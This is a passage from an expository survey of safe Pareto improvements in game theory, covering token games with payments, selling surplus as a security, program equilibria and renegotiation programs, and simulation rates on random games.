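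No other lines would make two announcements of Dare less harmful in total. Let M be the sum of the two slopes and B the sum of the two constants. Neither player's payoff of 5 may fall, so 5M + B ≥ 10. When both swerve, the total cannot exceed 8, so 3M + B ≤ 8. Subtracting gives M ≥ 1. The total after two announcements of Dare is

−9M + B = (3M + B) − 12M ≤ 8 − 12 = −4.

Chicken with Concede has an unused action that supplies the extra value. Asymmetric Chicken has none. It differs from Symmetric Chicken only in that Player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 when she dares and Player 2 swerves. Neither player has a strictly dominated action, yet the players still have an SPI:

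| Announcements | Default payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare, Dare** | −9, −9 | −6, −9 | Crash with probability 0.88, otherwise (Dare, Swerve); Player 2 pays 1.2 |
| **Dare, Swerve** | 6, 1 | 6, 1 | (Dare, Swerve); no payment |
| **Swerve, Dare** | 1, 5 | 2, 5 | (Dare, Swerve); Player 1 pays 4 |
| **Swerve, Swerve** | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 | (Dare, Swerve) with probability 0.6, otherwise both swerve; Player 1 pays 1.2 |

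The third row shows where the gain comes from. A win for Player 1 is worth 7 in total, compared with 6 for a win for Player 2. So if the announcements favour Player 2, he lets Player 1 win, and she pays him enough to leave him with 5.

Only Player 1 gains. The payoffs (6, 1) have the highest total in the game, so raising one player's payoff would lower the other's, and both must stay the same. Player 2 has payoffs above and below 1, so changing the slope of his line would make him worse off in some outcome. Player 1's line must keep 6 at 6, so it has the form 6 − m₁(6 − v). When Player 2 wins he must get 5, which leaves at most 2 for her, so 6 − 5m₁ ≤ 2 and m₁ ≥ 0.8. A smaller slope gives her more in every outcome worth less than 6 to her, so 0.8v + 1.2 is the best line for her in every outcome.

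No method without payments in which players pursue their real payoffs helps here. Disarmament fails because there are no actions worth removing. Plain token games fail because (6, 1) and (1, 5) are both Pareto-optimal among the feasible payoffs, and they remain so if players can destroy utility. Assigning new utilities to representatives who play the game directly also fails, because there are no unused actions for them to play instead. A simple SPI would need a total payoff of 6 + 5 = 11, but only 7 is available.

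Sauerberg and Oesterheld's Theorem 3 covers games with any number of players. **A token SPI with payments exists exactly when either no outcome of Ḡ has the total W\*, or some player meets all three of these conditions:**

- She gets the same payoff in every outcome of Ḡ whose total is W*.
- That payoff is her highest or her lowest in Ḡ.
- She has at least one other payoff in Ḡ.

If every outcome of Ḡ has a total below W*, the players can split the smallest shortfall equally and add each player's share to her payoff in every outcome. In Chicken with Concede, the smallest shortfall is 2, so adding 1 to every payoff is an SPI. If some outcomes reach W*, the payoffs in those outcomes are fixed. A player who meets the conditions has only one fixed payoff, and it is either her highest or her lowest. Her other payoffs can rise towards it if it is her highest, or away from it if it is her lowest.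 The outcomes that give her those other payoffs all have totals below W*, so a small enough increase is possible. A player who fails any of the conditions has two fixed payoffs, a fixed payoff in the middle of her range, or no other payoff to improve. If every player fails, nobody can gain.

Symmetric Chicken fails the test because three of its outcomes tie for the highest total payoff, 6, and each driver's payoff differs across the three. A tiny advantage for Player 1 would be enough to pass the test, but the gain would also be tiny. If her payoff for winning is 5 + δ, her smallest possible slope is 4/(4 + δ). With δ = 1, this game is Asymmetric Chicken, and her payoff after two announcements of Dare rises by 3. With δ = 0.04, it rises by only about 0.14.

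Payments do more for players who can also give representatives new utilities. When such players pair each outcome of Ḡ with another outcome of G, the second outcome only needs a total payoff at least as high, rather than a payoff at least as high for each player. In Chicken with Concede, Player 2 can let Concede stand for Dare. If both representatives would have dared, the result is (Dare, Concede), worth 8 in total, and the players can take 4 each. If only Player 2's representative would have dared, the result is (Swerve, Concede), and Player 1 pays Player 2 at least 5. The players never crash, because their representatives still act on the payoffs of the original game.

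### A linear program for payments

Players who announce for themselves can find their lines with a small linear program. Its variables are the slope mᵢ and the constant bᵢ for each player i. In the sums below, v runs over the payoff vectors of Ḡ:

- maximise Σᵥ Σᵢ (mᵢvᵢ + bᵢ − vᵢ), the sum of all gains,
- subject to mᵢ ≥ 0 for every player i,
- mᵢvᵢ + bᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every player i and every v, so that no payoff falls,
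- Σᵢ (mᵢvᵢ + bᵢ) ≤ W* for every v, so that the players can afford every new outcome.

The program does not need probabilities for lotteries because every total from the default's up to W* is available. For Asymmetric Chicken, the program has four variables and 14 constraints.

Every gain in the first line is at least zero, so the maximum is positive exactly when some player can gain. The maximum is 3 + 1 + 0.6 = 4.6 in Asymmetric Chicken and 0 in Symmetric Chicken. If the solution has a slope of zero, the players can mix in a little of the original game to make the slope positive, as in plain token games.

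The solution may therefore be better than any isomorphism SPI. Suppose that conceding in Chicken with Concede gave Player 1 a payoff of 10 instead of 8. The program would set both slopes to 0 and both constants to 5, so each player would get 5 whatever they announced. As in plain token games, an isomorphism SPI can approach these payoffs but not reach them. For example, the line 0.01v + 4.95 gives each player 4.86 when both announce Dare, and a smaller slope gives more. The players lose nothing in this example, because they can agree on 5 each.

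To find out whether a best isomorphism SPI exists, Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve a second program. It keeps the first program's maximum and makes the smallest slope and the total gain as large as possible. If both can be positive, the solution is a best SPI. Otherwise no best SPI exists, but some SPIs come arbitrarily close to the maximum.

The players can also maximise other objectives, such as the smaller of their two expected gains, with each gain calculated from that player's own beliefs. One adds a variable α that can be no greater than either expected gain, and maximises α. The same method works for any objective that is the minimum of a reasonable number of linear functions, and it also works for destroyed utility.

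The choice of objective can greatly affect the result. Suppose each driver in the original version of Chicken with Concede, where conceding is worth 8, is certain that she will dare and the other will swerve. The lines that maximise the smaller expected gain are then (13v + 9)/12 for both drivers. They raise a win from 5 to about 6.17, but each driver still loses 9 if both announce Dare. The line 0.5v + 2.5 cuts that loss to 2 but adds nothing to a win. Both agreements are safe, so the drivers need no probabilities to compare either one with the default, but their beliefs affect which of the two they prefer.

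### Selling the surplus to an outsider

In Asymmetric Chicken, two announcements of Dare still lead to a real crash 88% of the time. The drivers could avoid it by carrying out the best outcome and giving away the surplus. But they cannot keep any of it or give it to anyone they care about, since that would encourage them to announce Dare. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is to sell the surplus before anyone knows how large it will be:

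1. The players choose an outcome a* of G with the highest total, W*.
2. They create a security, a contract that pays its holder according to the announcements. If the announcements match outcome a of Ḡ, the players carry out a*, pay the holder W* − W(a), and settle among themselves so that each player i is left with uᵢ(a).
3. They sell the security to an outsider for a price x and divide the money equally.
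4. They make their announcements.

With n players, every payoff v becomes v + x/n. The new game is isomorphic to Ḡ and is a strict SPI whenever x > 0.

In Symmetric Chicken, the drivers can choose (Swerve, Swerve) as a*. If both announce Dare, they both swerve, which is worth 3 to each, and each pays the holder 12. Each is left with −9, as after a real crash. The holder receives 6 − (−18) = 24. After any other announcements the total is already 6, so the holder gets nothing. A buyer who expects the mixed equilibrium, in which each driver dares with probability 1/6, values the security at 24 · 1/36 = 2/3. If the buyer pays 2/3, each driver's payoff rises by 1/3 in every outcome. Their expected total under the equilibrium rises from 16/3 to 6, the highest total possible in the game.

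The Demand Game works the same way, although its countries cannot gain from a token game they play themselves, even with payments. The highest total payoff is 2 and the total from war is −6, so the security pays the difference, 8, if both countries announce an invasion. In the symmetric equilibrium, war has probability 1/16, so the security is worth 1/2, and each country's expected payoff rises from 3/4 to 1.

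Theorem 5 assumes a buyer who considers every outcome of Ḡ possible and no others, and who pays something for a security exactly when its expected value is positive. The scheme then fails to give the players an SPI only if every outcome of Ḡ has the same total and no other outcome of G has a higher one. In that case the security never pays anything. Otherwise some possible outcome falls short of W*, so the security may pay something. Because its holder can lose no more than the price, even a very cautious buyer should offer a little for it.

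A positive price may still be very low. **By Theorem 6, if the buyer has beliefs D and pays the security's full expected value under D, the players' expected total under D is W\*.** This is because they always carry out an outcome with that total, and their expected payment to the buyer under D equals the price they received. Competition among buyers could produce this price. For example, the winner of a second-price auction pays the second-highest bid, which is the full expected value if several bidders share the same beliefs.

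Both expectations use the buyer's beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the buyer pays 2/3 but each driver actually dares half the time. The default total is then 0 on average, and the sale raises it only to 2/3, far below 6. The buyer receives 6 on average for a security that cost 2/3. If the drivers never both announce Dare, the buyer loses the 2/3. The security is therefore an ordinary bet for the buyer, while the drivers act as insurers, receiving a fixed sum at the start and paying out if both announce Dare.

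The assumption of unlimited payments matters more here than in the other schemes. If each driver could pay only 6 of the 12 she owes, each would lose 3 instead of 9 when both announce Dare, before counting the sale price. Daring would then be worthwhile whenever the other driver's probability of daring was below 1/3, instead of 1/6. The games would no longer be isomorphic, so the proof of safety would fail. The assumption may not hold for a crash that kills both drivers, because the harm may be greater than any payment could match.

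The sale itself must not change how the players announce either, which is why the scheme needs the three assumptions mentioned earlier. Symmetric Chicken shows what each of them prevents:

- **The players make no other commitments before the sale.** Suppose Player 2 follows the mixed equilibrium and Player 1 publicly commits to dare. Her expected payoff from the announcements is still 8/3, because the equilibrium leaves her indifferent. But the security is now worth 24 · 1/6 = 4, so her share of the price rises from 1/3 to 2. Player 2 pays for this, as his expected payoff falls from 3 to 4/3 even after he receives his own share.
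- **The buyer cannot influence play.** A buyer could offer each driver 10.5 for announcing Dare. Each would then do better by daring whatever the other did, and the buyer would pay out 21 to collect 24.
- **The price does not change the players' beliefs about each other.** A high price suggests that someone expects both drivers to dare, which could persuade a driver to swerve when she would have dared. Holding the money in escrow prevents this by keeping the price hidden.

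If no outsider is willing to assign probabilities, two groups of players with separate games can exchange their securities without any other payment. For example, each of two pairs of drivers could promise to pay the other pair 24 if both of its own drivers announce Dare. Neither pair can lose, since what it receives comes on top of its default payoffs. Each pair's gain is now random instead of fixed, and it is strict as long as both drivers in the other pair might dare. But each pair profits when the other clashes, so the condition that the holder cannot influence play has to apply to both pairs.

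## Making the improvement hold in games between programs

Most of the agreements described so far depend on conditional promises. Aliceland will keep its army at home only if Bobbesia does too, and each country needs to know that the other could not gain by promising something else. Program games model such promises precisely by letting each player's commitment depend on the full text of everyone else's.

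### Programs that read one another

In a program game on G, each player submits a computer program that takes the other players' programs as input and returns an action in G for its own player. The players then receive the payoffs u of the resulting outcome. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

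Preston McAfee described the standard example for the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1984. Both players submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The two copies have the same text, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, although the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma itself is mutual defection. The program compares only text, so it doesn't need to predict what the other program will do. The drawback is that a copy with one extra space counts as a different program.

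The parliaments in the Demand Game can't write an ordinary program of this kind for their SPI, because they don't know which demands their commissions should make. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an instruction, "play Πᵢ(G′)", which tells player i's representative to choose an action for G′ as well as she can. The player who submits the program need not understand how the representative chooses. If G′ is the altered game without armies, both parliaments can submit:

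*If the other program is identical to this one, play Πᵢ(G′). Otherwise, play DM.*

If Bobbesia submits any other program, Aliceland invades. Bobbesia's best reply is then to defend its own territory, which gives it a payoff of 0. Every outcome of the altered game gives Bobbesia at least 0, so it cannot gain by submitting a different program.

Contracts between people can work the same way. Aliceland's contract with its commission could promise to pay it according to the altered table, provided that Bobbesia's contract contains the same clause. The countries could also use a joint contract that takes effect only when both have signed.

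### Why every safe improvement can be an equilibrium

The general result depends on how severely the other players can punish someone. Player j's minimax payoff is

vⱼ = min over s₋ⱼ of max over aⱼ of uⱼ(aⱼ, s₋ⱼ),

where s₋ⱼ is a strategy of the other players, possibly randomised. It is the lowest payoff to which they can hold her if she replies to their strategy as well as possible. It is 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 in Symmetric Chicken and 0 in the Demand Game. Oesterheld and Conitzer's Theorem 1 states:

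**If G′ is an SPI on G, and default play guarantees each player at least her minimax payoff, then Π(G′) is the outcome of some program equilibrium.**

To prove this, let every player submit the same text, with separate instructions for each player where their roles differ:

1. If all the programs are identical, play Πᵢ(G′).
2. If only player j's program is different, play your part of the strategy that holds j to vⱼ.
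3. In any other case, play some fixed action.

If everyone submits this text, the representatives play G′ and the outcome is Π(G′). If player j alone submits something else, the others punish her and she gets at most vⱼ. By staying with the shared text, she would have got

uⱼ(Π(G′)) ≥ uⱼ(Π(G)) ≥ vⱼ.

The first inequality holds because G′ is an SPI, and the second is the condition on default play, so player j can't gain by deviating. Line 3 doesn't affect the argument, because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand changes by one player at a time. If the punishment is randomised, the programs must make their random choices after everyone has submitted, so that player j's program can't read the results in advance.

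On a strict reading, the condition on default play fails in the Demand Game, because default play may end in war, which gives each country −3, while a country that plays RM always gets at least 0. The equilibrium still exists, because the proof requires only that Π(G′), the play of the altered game, gives each player at least vⱼ, and it does.

The condition matters if an SPI makes a disaster milder but does not remove it. Suppose two drivers' representatives were certain to crash in Symmetric Chicken, and an SPI raised the payoff from −9 to −2. Each driver would still do better by leaving the agreement and swerving, for a payoff of at least 1.

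### What equilibrium does not settle

The same proof works for any outcome that gives each player at least her minimax payoff. For example, the shared text could tell Aliceland to play DM and Bobbesia to play RM. Bobbesia would get 0, but submitting another program would not help, because Aliceland would still invade. This is also an equilibrium, as is the mirror image in which Bobbesia takes the desert. Theorem 1 shows that an SPI is stable once both sides expect it, but not why they would expect it rather than another equilibrium.

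Players whose programs fail to match can end up worse off than by default. The version of the Demand Game with the extra action DL′ has two SPIs, one better for Aliceland and the other better for Bobbesia. If each parliament submits the matching program for the SPI it prefers, the texts differ, so both countries play DM and war is certain, whereas by default it was only possible.

The parliaments could avoid this by replacing "otherwise, play DM" with "otherwise, play Πᵢ(G)", which returns to default play. But this weakens the deterrent, because if Bobbesia expects Aliceland's commission to refrain, it can submit "always play DM" and take the desert.

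### Changed preferences as the commitment itself

The economist Amartya Sen used altered preferences for a different purpose, and the sociologist Werner Raub built on his work. In their approach, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma tells her representative to prefer cooperation if the other side cooperates, and defection otherwise. She could do this by having the representative value defecting against a cooperator at 0 instead of 4.

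If both players change their representatives' preferences in this way, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains one, but it is worse for both players. If only Player 1 makes the change, Player 2's representative still defects, so Player 1's does too, and she gets 2, as she would have by default. The new preferences therefore act as a conditional promise to cooperate, without needing a clause about the other player's instructions.

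In an SPI for the Demand Game, the matching clause provides the commitment. The altered utilities only keep the commissions' incentives the same as in the original game.

### Players who have beliefs about each other's programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues study players who have probabilistic beliefs about one another's programs and submit whatever program maximises their expected utility, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer's players assign no probabilities to default play. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' subjective equilibrium, each program is optimal given its player's beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong, which makes the concept weaker than Nash equilibrium.

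Players with wrong beliefs can fail to coordinate even when their programs can read each other. In the Scheduling Game, slots 1, 2 and 3 are worth (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1), and a missed meeting is worth nothing. Suppose Player 1 thinks that Player 2 will probably submit a program that chooses slot 2 but switches to slot 1 against any program that always chooses slot 1. Her best choice is then "always slot 1". If Player 2 has the corresponding belief about her, he submits "always slot 2", and they both get nothing.

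DiGiovanni and colleagues add renegotiation to such programs. A renegotiation program contains a default program and a function that maps each outcome of G to one at least as good for both players. It works as follows:

1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default program against it.
2. If it is, work out the outcome a that the two default programs would produce against each other.
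3. Apply both players' functions to a. If they give the same outcome, play your part of that outcome.
4. If they give different outcomes, play your part of a.

The rule that sends missed meetings to slot 3 is one such function. Turning every pair of programs into renegotiation programs with a shared function is an SPI, because the defaults stay the same and the players depart from them only for an outcome that is at least as good for both.

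Players might still choose not to take part, because a willingness to renegotiate could invite tougher demands. For example, Player 2 could submit a program that chooses slot 1 if Player 1's program is an ordinary "always slot 1" program, but always chooses slot 2 if Player 1 submits a version that renegotiates. Player 1 would then do worse by adding renegotiation.

DiGiovanni and colleagues exclude this by assuming that players are certain that nobody will punish renegotiation. If two programs do not end up renegotiating with each other, each must treat the other as it would treat the default program inside it. Player 1 can then compare any program she was considering with a version that adds renegotiation:

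- If Player 2's program doesn't renegotiate, it responds to both versions in the same way, so her payoff is the same.
- If it renegotiates but its function gives a different outcome from hers, both sides play their defaults, and her payoff is again the same.
- If the two functions give the same outcome, she does at least as well as before.

Adding renegotiation therefore never lowers her expected payoff, whatever probabilities she assigns to these cases. But it may leave that payoff unchanged, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that indifferent players choose to renegotiate.

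DiGiovanni and colleagues defend the no-punishment assumption by arguing that a player has no obvious reason to treat two programs differently if both treat her the same way. This is plausible if everyone submits programs at the same time. If one player moves first, her willingness to renegotiate might reveal private information, and they leave that case open.

### What players can secure without choosing the same improvement

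Renegotiation programs still fail if the players choose different functions. Player 1 might want to replace missed meetings with meetings in slot 1, while Player 2 prefers slot 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. They briefly suggest that a player could submit a compliant instruction that accepts whichever SPI the others demand, unless that SPI could itself be safely improved. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution that does not require a player to give in to the other's demand.

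In their solution, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the default outcome. If the two sets overlap, a "selection function" picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal within the overlap. Otherwise, the default outcome stands.

The players need a common selection function, much as they need to agree on a programming language, but they have no reason to bargain over which one. They could reach the same results with another function by changing their sets.

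Let mᵢ be the lowest payoff that player i gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. The pair (m₁, m₂) is called the Pareto meet minimum. If the players in the Scheduling Game can use lotteries, the Pareto-optimal payoffs lie on the line from (3, 1) to (1, 3), so m₁ and m₂ are both 1.

Suppose the programs would otherwise end with payoffs (x₁, x₂). Player 1 extends her set by adding every outcome that gives

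- herself at least the larger of x₁ and m₁, and
- Player 2 exactly the larger of x₂ and m₂.

Player 2 extends his set in the same way, with the roles reversed. If the players would otherwise miss each other, Player 1 adds the payoffs from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and Player 2 adds those from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The table shows what happens if Player 1 originally accepts only her favourite outcome:

| What Player 2 accepts | Player 1 accepts only (3, 1) | Player 1 extends her set |
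|---|---|---|
| **Only (1, 3)** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **(1, 3) and his extension** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Any improvement on 0, 0** | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |

Player 1 never loses anything by extending her set here. In the last row, the overlap contains everything from (1, 1) to (3, 1). These outcomes all give Player 2 the same payoff, so only the best one for Player 1 is Pareto-optimal within the overlap. She can therefore accept (1, 1) from a stubborn opponent and still get 3 from a generous one.

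Her extension has to depend on Player 2's program. Suppose that, against one program, the players would have agreed on a lottery worth 2 to her and 0.8 to him without the extension. If she added (1, 1) to her set regardless of his program, and he also accepted it, the selection function might select it and cut her payoff from 2 to 1. Against that program, a conditional extension adds only the outcomes from (2, 1) to (3, 1), which are all at least as good for her as the lottery and better for him.

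Theorem 3 generalises this example. It assumes that nobody punishes these programs for being willing to renegotiate. It also assumes that if one player adds outcomes to her set, the other either leaves his unchanged or adds only outcomes that she added. Finally, the selection function must be "transitive", meaning that if the players add outcomes that are all at least as good for everyone as the one selected before, the new selection is also at least as good for everyone.

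Under these assumptions, Player 1's extension either makes no difference or leads to an outcome at least as good for both players. If both players extend their sets, the two extensions have in common the outcome that gives each player the larger of xᵢ and mᵢ. The theorem concludes:

**For any subjective equilibrium that gives some player less than mᵢ, there is another, with the same beliefs and extended sets, that gives every player i at least mᵢ.**

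A player can't secure this payoff alone, because the guarantee requires both players to extend their sets. In the first row of the table, Player 1 extends hers and still gets 0. Each player may also be indifferent about extending, since a player who is certain that the other will never accept anything in her extension expects to gain nothing by adding it. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore rely again on indifferent players choosing to accept more outcomes.

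The strength of the guarantee depends on the game. In Symmetric Chicken, it gives each driver at least 1, compared with −9 from a crash. In the full Demand Game, it gives no protection against war. Invading an unarmed neighbour gives the invader 5 and the victim −5. This outcome is Pareto-optimal because no other outcome gives the invader as much, so the lowest Pareto-optimal payoff for each country is −5, which is worse than the −3 from war. If the game contained only the four armed outcomes, the guarantee would be 0 for each country.

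### Why the players can't be sure of more

Player 1 could also accept (2, 2), but Player 2 would then have a reason to remove (3, 1) from his set. If he would otherwise have accepted (3, 1), this would leave her with one point less. Her extension avoids this because it never offers him more than m₂ unless he would have got more anyway.

Several rounds of renegotiation don't solve the problem. Suppose Player 1 is sure that Player 2 will end up accepting any outcome that gives Player 1 up to 2.9. She therefore expects that they can reach (2.9, 1.1), so she has no reason to accept outcomes that give him more than 1.1. If he has the same belief about her, both are too optimistic, and they end up with 1.1 each, a total of 2.2 out of the 4 points available.

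They could reach this result in two rounds, first agreeing on 1.05 each and then on 1.1 each. Both would gain in every round but finish only slightly above the guarantee. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this can happen in any bargaining problem that meets some technical conditions. For any fixed number of rounds and any margin, however small, some beliefs satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 3 but leave every player within that margin of mᵢ.

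### Acting on the default directly

Renegotiation programs need no isomorphism assumption, because they run the default programs and improve on the result. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld apply a similar idea, partly inspired by DiGiovanni and colleagues, to players who can credibly reveal how they would have played. The players choose a function Ψ and commit to carry out Ψ(a) whenever default play would have ended in a. The new outcome is then

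Ψ(Π(G)),

whatever Π is. For a utility-function SPI, the players have to infer how their representatives would play G′ from how they would play G. Here the commitment itself creates the outcome correspondence. The players still use the elimination assumption to determine which outcomes of G are possible, but they never have to predict play in a second game.

They also don't have to preserve anyone's incentives, which allows larger improvements. In the Complicated Temptation Game, by default the robots get 1 each if they choose different projects. The SPI with altered utilities raises these payoffs only to (3, 2) or (2, 2), because the new game must still penalise a mismatch. If both owners can reveal their robots' default choices, they can replace a mismatch with (R1, F1), worth 5 and 3, or with (R2, F2), worth 3 and 5.

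Finding an SPI is also computationally easy. One exists exactly when some outcome of Ḡ is not Pareto-optimal among the outcomes that the players can commit to. Without lotteries, the players can compare each outcome of Ḡ with each outcome of G, which takes 4 × 16 = 64 comparisons in the Complicated Temptation Game, and then choose the best replacement for each outcome of Ḡ separately. With lotteries, they can find the replacements in polynomial time by linear programming. In both cases, they can also efficiently maximise a weighted sum of their payoffs, with weights that may reflect each player's own beliefs about the default.

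In return, each player must be able to see what the others would have done by default, in a form that nobody can fake. Other schemes leave this hidden. Statements are not enough, because a player could choose hers for its effect, just as she could choose her moves in a token game that the players play themselves. A public commitment to follow a forthcoming paper's advice would work, because anyone can check the paper later.

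A program's source code can provide the evidence. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players can read one another's code exactly, that every program finishes running, and that a program can verify whether another follows the required template. They acknowledge that these assumptions are idealised, but suggest that the results could inform commitments such as climate bills that take effect only if other countries pass similar ones.

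### When only one player can reveal her default

When only Player 1 can reveal her default, she still has to predict how Player 2 will respond. In the Complicated Temptation Game, she can commit to play R1 if her robot would have played T1, and R2 if it would have played T2. As in the SPI with altered utilities, Player 2's robot then stops controlling access and faces the same choice between projects as it would have by default. To prove that this is an SPI, Sauerberg and Oesterheld need a version of the isomorphism assumption for Player 2. Player 1's payoffs don't have to match, because her default determines what she does.

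In an ordinary isomorphism SPI, if one isomorphism is Pareto-improving, all of them are. This no longer holds when only Player 2's payoffs have to match. Suppose Player 2 is indifferent between two default actions, which give Player 1 payoffs of 1 and 3. Under her commitment, he is indifferent between two new actions, which give her 2 and 4. She gains if the default action worth 3 to her corresponds to the new one worth 4, but loses if it corresponds to the one worth 2. She therefore has to check every possible matching.

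Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether such a unilateral SPI exists is NP-hard, even with two players. They don't know whether the problem is in NP. Finding one improving isomorphism is not enough to verify a "yes" answer, because symmetries in the other players' payoffs in Ḡ may allow another that is harmful. Without such symmetries, there is only one isomorphism to check, and the problem is NP-complete.

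## How often random games admit a safe improvement

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld estimate how common SPIs are by generating random games and searching each game for them. Payments make by far the largest difference. Token games without payments yield an SPI in about a tenth of the random games, and adding payments raises this to almost half, though usually only one player gains.

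### The simulation

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, or 350,000 in all. They drew every payoff independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For the main results, they repeatedly removed any action that another single action strictly dominates (pure dominance). They then looked for the best SPI of each kind.

The experiments exclude 2 by 2 games because a random game of that size either has no dominated action or reduces to a single outcome, and then token games achieve no more than simple SPIs. They stop at 9 by 9 because larger games take longer to search and are less often reducible. Although finding a utility-function SPI is NP-complete, an ordinary depth-first search was fast enough at these sizes. The main run took about 17 hours on a laptop.

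The gain from an SPI is the average increase in the players' total payoff, treating every outcome of Ḡ as equally likely. In Asymmetric Chicken, for example, the token game with payments raises the total by 3, 0, 1 and 0.6 in the four outcomes, so its gain is 4.6/4 = 1.15. The means in the table cover all the games, apparently counting the gain as zero where no SPI exists.

| Kind of SPI | Exists, pure dominance | Exists, mixed dominance | Relative increase | Mean gain, pure | Mean gain, mixed |
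|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | 7.5% | 10.0% | 33% | 0.0435 | 0.0525 |
| **Simple, with payments** | 10.1% | 13.8% | 36% | 0.0504 | 0.0627 |
| **Utility-function** | 6.4% | 8.5% | 32% | 0.0417 | 0.0499 |
| **Utility-function, with duplicate actions** | 7.4% | 9.5% | 28% | 0.0478 | 0.0558 |
| **Utility-function, with payments** | 12.1% | 18.1% | 50% | 0.0530 | 0.0686 |
| **Plain token game** | 9.0% | 13.5% | 49% | 0.0461 | 0.0588 |
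| **Token game with destroyed utility** | 10.6% | 16.4% | 54% | 0.0492 | 0.0645 |
| **Token game with payments** | 46.3% | 51.6% | 11% | 0.1508 | 0.1660 |

In the row with duplicate actions, the players can give their representatives several copies of one action and assign different utilities to each copy. With this many games, the sampling error is less than 0.2 percentage points for every existence rate. But the rates are averages over the seven sizes, so a different range of sizes would have given different rates.

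### Why large games rarely reduce

Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021) point out in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* that one action strictly dominates another with probability 1/2ⁿ if the opponent has n actions, since it must give a higher payoff against each of them. In a 3 by 3 game, there are 12 comparisons (six per player), each with a 1/8 chance of dominance, so the expected number of cases is 1.5. In a 9 by 9 game, there are 144 comparisons, but each has a 1/512 chance, so the expected number is 0.28. At least 72% of random 9 by 9 games therefore contain no dominated action. Alon and colleagues also find that fewer than 5% of games reduce to a single outcome once each player has seven or more actions.

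Every method that depends on unused actions is limited when dominance removes nothing. Altered utilities and token games without payments can then produce only simple SPIs, which in this case require one outcome that is best for both players. The probability that such an outcome exists is 1/9 in a random 3 by 3 game and 1/81 in a random 9 by 9 game.

### Why payments help token games so much

Ties have probability zero in these games, so only one outcome has the highest total payoff. By the existence theorem for payments, an SPI fails to exist only if Ḡ contains only that outcome, or if Ḡ contains it and it gives both players a payoff in the middle of their range.

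An outcome with a high total payoff usually gives both players high payoffs, so the outcome with the highest total is often at least one player's favourite. When payoffs are drawn uniformly at random, this happens in about 69% of 3 by 3 games and 26% of 9 by 9 games. Payments therefore create SPIs in many games that cannot be simplified by removing dominated strategies.

Payments help the other methods much less. A simple SPI with payments still requires a total payoff large enough to give both players their highest payoffs in Ḡ at once, and a utility-function SPI with payments still requires unused actions.

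The simulation leaves out some schemes that would probably have succeeded more often. If the buyer meets the conditions of Theorem 5, selling a security to an outside buyer fails in a random game only when Ḡ consists of a single outcome and that outcome has the highest total. Token games in which representatives pursue assigned utilities need only one outcome in Ḡ that is not Pareto-optimal. Even in a 3 by 3 game, the probability that none of the nine outcomes is a Pareto improvement on another is 1 in 362,880. The low rates in the table therefore reflect the limits of those particular commitments, not a lack of room for improvement in random games.

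### Who gains

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also record, under pure dominance, whether one player or both could have a strict gain:

| Kind of SPI | Only one player can gain | Both players can gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | 0% | 7.5% |
| **Simple, with payments** | 0% | 10.1% |
| **Utility-function** | 0% | 6.4% |
| **Utility-function, with payments** | 0% | 12.1% |
| **Plain token game** | 1.0% | 8.0% |
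| **Token game with destroyed utility** | 2.6% | 8.0% |
| **Token game with payments** | 33.0% | 13.3% |

About 71% of the SPIs from token games with payments can benefit only one player. In Asymmetric Chicken, for instance, only Player 1 gains. She cannot safely pay Player 2 a fixed fee to sign. She gains nothing in the outcome with the highest total payoff, so the fee would leave her worse off there.

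This makes the 46.3% less impressive, because player 2 loses nothing by signing such an agreement but would have a reason to refuse if there were even a small legal fee. If both players must be able to gain, token games with payments yield an SPI in 13.3% of random games, only slightly more than utility-function SPIs with payments. The SPIs that payments add also tend to be smaller, since payments make token SPIs about five times as common but multiply the mean gain by only about 3.3.

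Destroying utility raises the share of random games that have a token SPI by 1.6 percentage points, and all of that increase comes from agreements that benefit one player, as the theory predicts.

A game may have several SPIs that favour different players, so the players may still disagree about which one to adopt. Payments make agreement harder. In token games where the players' favourite SPIs conflict, the other player's favourite gives a player on average 15% of her largest possible gain without payments and 9% with them.

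### The effect of mixed dominance

When Sauerberg and Oesterheld reduced the same games by mixed dominance, the existence rates rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, a relative increase of 11% to 54%. Token games with payments had the smallest relative increase because they depend least on dominance.

A stronger rule for removing actions can eliminate an SPI that exists under a weaker one. Suppose one outcome is best for both players. If pure dominance leaves that outcome and others, agreeing on the best one is a simple SPI. If mixed dominance, the stronger rule, leaves only the best outcome, no SPI exists because nothing improves on it. The players are no worse off under mixed dominance, since they only have stronger grounds for expecting default play to produce the best outcome.

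The higher rates apply only if players trust their representatives to recognise mixed dominance. Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang had people play 3 by 3 games with random payoffs, and Alon and colleagues reanalysed the data. Participants were roughly twice as likely to choose an action dominated only by a mixture as one dominated by another single action. Software might do better, but someone who expects people to play the game should rely on the rates for pure dominance.

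### How far the rates apply to real conflicts

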